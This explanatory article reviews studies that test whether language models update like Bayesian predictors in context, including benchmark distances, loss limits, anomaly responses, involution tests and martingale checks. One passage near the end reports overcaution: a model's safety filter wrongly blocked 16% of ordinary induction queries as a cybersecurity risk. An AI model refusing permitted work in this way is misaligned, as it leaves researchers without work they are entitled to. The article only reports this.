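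The mistakes suggest that the models often copied from the prompt. Of the wrong answers, 41% repeated an output shown in the prompt, and after eight examples 70% did. This copying reuses the context rather than recalling training data, but it is the kind of surface pattern that the copying predictors imitate.

A further example sometimes turned a language model's right answer into a wrong one, about once for every two wrong answers it corrected. The exact predictor had one such reversal for every nine corrections. A reversal alone is not evidence against Bayesian updating, as an example from Ozelim and Zenil shows. Suppose the true rule has a prior probability of 0.2. A rival with probability 0.5 gives the same answer to the query, and another with probability 0.3 gives a different one. At first the right answer has probability 0.7. If the next example eliminates the first rival, that probability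 drops to 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and the best guess is wrong. Once an example eliminates the other rival too, the best guess is right again and stays right. The exact predictor always recovered in this way, but in 24% of the cases where a language model had solved a task at some point, its answer after eight examples was wrong.

### What the distance leaves open

Ozelim and Zenil chose equal numbers of continuation tasks for each output length from three to eight bits and for three levels of complexity, because a random draw from the prior would have produced mostly short, simple outputs. The exact posterior is the best predictor for tasks drawn from the prior, but not for the selected tasks. Its average log loss on them was 2.65 bits per symbol, compared with 1.59 for the keystroke predictor. The language models averaged about 3.4 bits, but 39 of the 80 runs with continuation scores predicted the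 actual symbols better than the exact posterior did, so a large distance from the posterior does not necessarily mean poor prediction here.

The end symbol alone accounts for 89% of the distance on continuation tasks. Every selected output has at least three bits, but the exact posterior does not account for this selection and gives average probabilities of 0.37 and 0.82 to an ending after one and two bits. A model that correctly predicts another bit at those points therefore scores worse. The models also made a real error before the first bit, where the median model gave an ending a probability of 0.44 and the posterior gives it zero.

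When Ozelim and Zenil ignored the end symbol and compared only the probabilities of 0 and 1, 69 of 80 runs were still farther from the posterior than the keystroke predictor. Their average divergence was 0.121 bits, compared with the predictor's 0.057. The main finding therefore still holds, but in a weaker form. However, ranking the models on 0 and 1 alone gives an order almost unrelated to the ranking that includes the end symbol. Two of the benchmark's results, that larger models come no closer to the posterior and that instruction tuning moves models away from it, therefore mostly reflect how models predict the end of an output.

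The prompt mentions only a fixed hidden program and omits the five instructions, the preference for short programs, the time limit and the selection of tasks. A model could reasonably have a different prior, such as one over Python programs. The distance therefore depends on both the model's prior and its ability to update, and Ozelim and Zenil do not claim that a rational model should have matched their posterior.

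Measurement problems can also distort the scores. Most providers return probabilities for only the most probable tokens, so the benchmark assigns a missing symbol a probability of about one in a billion. Two base models with different designs received identical scores because the software was using this filler value, and the researchers had to rerun 19 configurations with longer token lists. In another case, three models failed to give usable probabilities under an unsuitable prompt format. The software recorded a uniform prediction instead, which improved their divergence to 0.189 bits. With the correct format, the models in that experiment scored between 0.333 and 0.668 bits.

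### A loss limit that does not depend on one prior

Ozelim and Zenil also derive a test that works without choosing a particular prior. Suppose a predictor averages over deterministic rules, each of which fixes the whole output, and gives the true rule a prior weight w. The true rule gives probability 1 to every symbol that actually appears. The average therefore gives the whole sequence a probability of at least w, and adding up the log losses gives

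total loss = −log₂ P(whole sequence) ≤ log₂(1/w)

The limit holds however long the sequence is and whatever other rules the predictor considers. With a weight of 1/1024, the total loss is at most 10 bits. If a predictor loses more than that, it either gave the true rule a weight below 1/1024 or is not a Bayesian average of this kind. Whenever the best guess is wrong, the predictor gave the true symbol a probability of at most 1/2, which adds at least one bit to the loss. A predictor with w = 1/1024 can therefore also make at most ten wrong best guesses in total.

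The total loss exceeded 10 bits in 86.7% of the 23,998 combinations of a model configuration and an output, and it exceeded 20 bits in 39.3%. Resampling the models and tasks gave lower confidence limits of 68% and 21% for these percentages.

The exact predictor would also exceed 10 bits on many of these tasks. An output has 6.5 symbols on average, including the end symbol, so at 2.65 bits per symbol the exact predictor loses about 17 bits per output. By the same calculation, the keystroke predictor loses about 10 bits and the language models about 22. A prior over programs normally gives the true rule a small weight, and even a single three-instruction program has a weight below 1/1024. The result therefore rules out priors that gave the true rules a larger weight, but not Bayesian prediction in general.

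Subtracting the exact predictor's loss gives a more informative comparison. If a predictor's prior includes the whole program prior as one component with weight w, its loss can exceed the exact predictor's by at most log₂(1/w) bits. The excess was above 10 bits in 29.6% of cases, with a lower confidence limit of 12%. In those cases, the program prior's weight could have been at most 1/1024, which is plausible for models that had no information about the machine.

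Longer sequences would make the test much stronger. Because the total loss has a fixed limit, the loss per symbol must eventually approach zero, whatever the prior. But the benchmark's outputs end by the ninth symbol. At symbols five to eight, the models still lost 2.3 bits per step, of which 1.7 came from the end symbol. The remaining 0.6 came from the 0s and 1s and was falling, as expected if the total is limited.

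The limit also assumes that the rules are noise-free. A predictor that expects 5% of the bits to be errors loses at least 0.07 bits on every symbol, so its total loss grows indefinitely even though it follows Bayes' rule.

### Responses to anomalies

The November 2026 preprint *When Should an In-Context Learner Expand Its Hypothesis Space?* (Li, Chen and colleagues) compares language models with a range of priors instead of one. The inputs are the numbers 1 to 16, each with a label of 0 or 1. Usually a threshold separates the labels, for example 0 up to 3 and 1 from 4 onwards. Sometimes the rule is an interval, with label 1 only between a lower and an upper limit. Random noise flips 8% of the labels. If inputs 14 and 15 repeatedly have label 0 although a threshold at 4 fits everything else, the rule may be an interval that ends at 13, in which case input 16 should also have label 0.

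To measure how strongly a model responds to such evidence, Li and colleagues built pairs of histories. Every threshold rule fits both histories in a pair equally well, but an interval could explain the anomalous labels in only one of them, because of where they lie. They measured how far the model's log odds for a new label shift between the two histories and divided this by the exact predictor's shift to get the model's share. Suppose the exact predictor's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.88. If the model's probability also starts at 0.50, it would rise to 0.83 with a share of 0.8, but only to 0.60 with a share of 0.2.

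The tests covered 14 checkpoints of OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, open language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With three anomalous inputs, the checkpoints made between 0.09 and 0.43 of the Bayesian shift, whereas every exact predictor that gives intervals a prior probability of at least 0.005 makes more than 0.80 of it. No checkpoint followed the curve of any prior in this family at other numbers of anomalies either, so a low prior for intervals does not explain the weak response.

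The models also changed their predictions in the wrong places. An exact predictor whose hypotheses include intervals changes its predictions above the interval's upper limit and barely changes them well below it, with a clear step at the limit. The language models showed no such step, and their predictions also changed well below the limit. A predictor whose hypotheses include only thresholds behaves similarly, because it accounts for the anomalies with a threshold that has moved.

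Li and colleagues trained small transformers on the same kind of data, with intervals in 25%, 2% or none of the sequences. The models' responses had the shape that Bayes' rule predicts for each of these priors, so the weak response is not a general limit of transformers.

The comparison varies only the prior probability given to intervals. A predictor that expects neighbouring inputs to have similar labels might apply Bayes' rule perfectly and still respond weakly, without a sharp step. The result rules out a broad set of priors over the study's own rules, which measuring the distance from one posterior cannot do, but it cannot rule out every prior that a language model may have learned from text.

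Further training of the small transformers shows that a network can diverge from a reference posterior for different reasons. When Li and colleagues removed the intervals from the data for 20,000 steps, the prior probability implied by the predictions fell from 0.25 to about four in 100 million, but the predictions still followed Bayes' rule for the new prior. When they rewarded the network for the probability it put on the correct label, rather than for low log loss, its log odds became eight to ten times as extreme, but the implied prior hardly changed. Either change would increase the divergence from the original posterior, so either could explain the distance that Ozelim and Zenil measured after instruction tuning.

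### Involutions on older models

Dalal and colleagues gave their involution test to five commercial models, all of which had successors by the time the results appeared in July 2026. The table compares them with the small transformer trained on the task.

| Model | Error in class probability | Entropy error (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.29 | 0.83 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.36 | 0.95 |
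| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 1.07 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| Trained transformer | 0.004 | 0.011 |

The uncertainty of the commercial models fell as they saw more pairs, and their class probabilities moved in the right direction. But the prompt described the function only as a bijection (a permutation) on the numbers 0 to 15. Read literally, this makes all permutations equally likely, whereas the reference assumes that half of all functions are involutions. After seven pairs that fit an involution, including two return queries, 362,880 permutations remain possible, and only 15 of them are involutions. The exact class probability is about 0.00004 under the literal prior and close to 1 under the reference. GPT-4o evidently did not use the literal prior, because it gave the involution's answer a probability of 98.7% where the evidence was strong.

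Dalal and colleagues had only rough estimates of the models' probabilities. OpenAI's interface returned the five most probable tokens, and they spread the remaining probability evenly over the other outputs. If 13 outputs are equally likely, the top five hold only 38% of the probability. For Claude and Gemini, they drew 20 answers per query and counted them. Twenty draws from a perfect predictor with 13 equally likely outputs give an entropy that is about 0.5 bits too low on average, which is nearly as large as Claude's entire entropy error. The bias is smaller when one output dominates, but it makes the Claude and Gemini figures hard to compare with the others. They say their results show the direction of the gap between these models and the trained transformer but don't measure it precisely.

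They also asked three of the models to think step by step before answering. GPT-4o was then right 9% of the time, Gemini 7.5% and Claude 6%, about the same as guessing among the unused outputs. When it answered immediately, GPT-4o was right 21% of the time. The experiment used only one prompt wording, and it is weak evidence about later models trained specifically to reason.

### Coherence tests without a reference posterior

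Some properties hold for every Bayesian predictor when the order of the data carries no information, so a researcher can test for them without calculating a posterior. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) uses one of these, the martingale property from the discussion of implicit priors, which requires that generating more data leave the prediction unchanged on average.

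In one example, 50 of the 100 patients in a drug trial have finished, and a researcher asks a language model to generate the remaining outcomes. Without new data, the model should on average give patient 100 the same chance of recovery as patient 51. If the average chance drifts as the model generates more outcomes, the model is learning from outcomes it generated itself.

Falck and colleagues tested Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on three synthetic problems. In their main example, predictions over short generated sequences had a property that Bayesian inference requires, but predictions over longer ones drifted. Uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way a Bayesian predictor's should. They conclude that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

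No prior over independent draws can produce the drift, so the test supports a broader conclusion than a comparison with a single posterior could. But that conclusion holds only if order carries no information, and language models are trained on many sequences in which it does. Suppose a predictor gives equal prior weight to a fair coin and to a source that strictly alternates between heads and tails and is equally likely to start with either. After heads, then tails, the alternating source has probability 2/3, so the predictor gives heads a probability of 5/6 on the next flip and 1/6 on the one after. The predictor applies Bayes' rule exactly but still violates the property. A failed test therefore shows that the model does not treat the data as exchangeable. The cause may be faulty updating or a prior under which order matters.

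A reply appeared in July 2025. Its first version, *LLMs are Bayesian, in Expectation, not in Realization* (2025), attributed the violations to positional encodings, the signals that tell a transformer where each symbol stands, and reported tests on GPT-3. The revised text has different experiments, mainly on Qwen2.5. Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that the models are not exactly Bayesian for every order of the examples, and ask how much log loss this costs. If p is the exact prediction, q the model's prediction for one order of the examples, and q̄ its average over all orders, then

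average of KL(p‖q) = KL(p‖q̄) + cost of using a single order

The last term is never negative, and it is zero when the order makes no difference.

Suppose a model has seen three heads and one tail. It gives heads a probability of 0.60 on the next flip when the earlier flips come in one order and 0.733 when they come in another, and the two orders are equally likely. The average is 2/3, the posterior predictive probability for a uniform prior. Predicting from one order chosen at random still has an expected log loss 0.015 bits higher than predicting 2/3, because the model matches the Bayesian answer only on average and not for either order.

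Chlon and colleagues measured a KL divergence from the exact prediction of 0.020 bits for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.011 bits for Qwen2.5-14B on sequences of 256 coin flips. With four symbols instead of two, the divergences were 0.039 and 0.022 bits. These numbers are small, but 256 flips determine a coin's bias very precisely. An exact predictor that has seen t flips loses about 0.72/t bits compared with an observer who knows the bias, by the formula used for the urns. It would lose 0.020 bits after 36 flips, so the smaller model predicted about as well as an exact predictor with a seventh of the data. The scores also come from a blend of 99% model and 1% uniform prediction, and the blending alone can add as much as 0.0145 bits.

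Chlon and colleagues compared the models' predictions with two simple rules to check whether a non-Bayesian method would explain them equally well. The first rule uses the observed frequencies as its predictions. The models were closer to the Bayesian prediction than to this rule, especially in short contexts, where the rule gives unseen symbols a probability of zero. The second rule adds one to each count. They label it frequentist, but it is the exact Bayesian prediction for a uniform prior. Their Bayesian reference adds one half instead, so comparing the two can only show which prior fits better.

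The two papers are compatible because they cover different models, and because a low loss on the next symbol does not prevent drift over a long generated sequence. The loss that Chlon and colleagues measured matters for predicting the next flip. Someone who lets a model generate the rest of a drug trial needs the property that Falck and colleagues tested, because the model's earlier errors affect its later predictions.

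### Newer models and stated priors

Tests of this kind are becoming harder to run on the newest models. When Ozelim and Zenil checked four leading developers in July 2026, only OpenAI's latest models still returned token probabilities, and only with reasoning switched off. Google had stopped after Gemini 2.5, xAI's current Grok models returned none, and Anthropic's interface had never offered them. The distance scores for GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.6 therefore describe those models with reasoning switched off.

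The benchmark includes only accuracy results for other recent models. Claude Fable 5 gave the right output for 99% of the final queries it answered, although its safety filter wrongly flagged 16% of all the induction queries as a cybersecurity risk and blocked them. High accuracy after eight examples is weak evidence about the posterior, because by then usually only one candidate remains.

Telling the model the prior would remove much of the ambiguity. Ozelim and Zenil plan to describe the machine, the prior and the selection of tasks in the prompt, but have not yet done so. Li and colleagues described their whole process to language models, including how often each kind of rule occurs, but then asked them to decide whether to pay for a predictor that also considers intervals, instead of asking for a prediction. The description made most of the models more willing to pay, but the increase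 was no larger when the history favored an interval than when it favored a threshold.

Reasoning helped models weigh the benefit of the better predictor against its price. Three models, Qwen 3 8B and two versions of OLMo 3 Think, weighed the two in nearly the right proportions when the prompt stated the benefit and they could reason first. When the models had to estimate the benefit from the history, only Qwen 3 8B finished its reasoning within the token limit, and its willingness to pay hardly depended on whether the history supported an interval.

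A direct test could give a model the same flips under two stated priors. After ten heads in a row, the probability that the next flip is heads is 0.917 if the coin's bias was drawn from a uniform distribution, and 0.800 if the bias was equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.3. A model that does not use the stated prior would give the same answer both times, whatever prior it learned from text.
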